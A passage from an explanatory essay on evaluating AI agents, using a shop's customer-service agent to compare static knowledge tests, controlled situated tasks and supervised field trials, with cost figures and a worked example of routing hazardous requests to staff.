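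Researchers also disagree about comparing AI with people. Ying and colleagues treat human responses as the standard for judging whether a system is human-like, including how much people vary and how sure they are. In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) object to evaluating AI with tests designed for people, such as intelligence and personality tests, and want tests designed for AI. The shop can accept both arguments because it isn't giving the agent a human psychological test, and it uses the staff's results to judge how difficult the requests are, not to define a correct refund. Ying and colleagues also say their advice may not apply in the same way where the goal is to outperform people.

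### When a static test is the better choice

A static test is better when the claim concerns knowledge or a single judgement. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning. Requiring a model to navigate a simulated classroom to find the problems would only add demands unrelated to mathematics.

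Static tests also suit deployments in which the system answers once, such as sending each incoming email to the right department.

They are also useful for frequent checks and for narrowing a long list of candidates. Narayanan's 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, 300 requests cost about $550. The shop can afford that before a major release but may not want to pay that for each of 20 candidate models after every small change. Some situations are also too dangerous to stage. A robot's maker shouldn't start an oil fire in a customer's kitchen, but it can ask the model what to do about burning oil and test the robot's movements in simulation.

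### Combining the layers

A battery of tests can use each method for the question it answers best.

| Layer | What the shop does | Question it answers | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Asks 200 questions about its policies | Does the agent know or correctly read the rules? | After every change |
| Controlled situated tasks | Runs 300 sampled requests on a copy of its systems | Can the agent find the facts, apply the rules and recover from mistakes? | Before each release |
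| Field trial | Supervises 1,000 live requests | Do the results hold with real customers? | Before giving the agent more freedom |

An agent that will have the policy document at work should also have it during the quiz. Otherwise the shop might reject an agent for failing to memorise something it could look up. An agent that still misreads the rules isn't ready for the more expensive layers. If an agent passes the quiz but fails the situated tasks, the shop can use ablations to look for the cause. If it passes both but does badly with real customers, the sample or the simulated customers were probably unrepresentative.

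The layers can also help the shop divide work between the agent and its staff. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system with predictable failures can be easier to deploy than a stronger one with unpredictable failures, because people can plan for the predictable ones. The shop already knows the agent is bad at hazardous requests, so it could have the agent pass those to staff. A static test can measure how many of these requests the agent recognises from the first message, and the situated tasks can show whether it notices a hazard that appears later in the conversation.

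Suppose the agent recognises 80% of the 500 hazardous requests each month and passes them to staff. Staff handle those 400 and, at their 92% success rate, fail on 32. The agent handles the other 100 and fails on about 60, if the hazards it misses are no harder than the rest. Failures drop from 300 to 92, although the agent is no better at handling hazardous requests itself. The field trial should also count the routine requests the agent passes on, because an agent that sent everything to staff would count as recognising every hazard without saving the shop anything.
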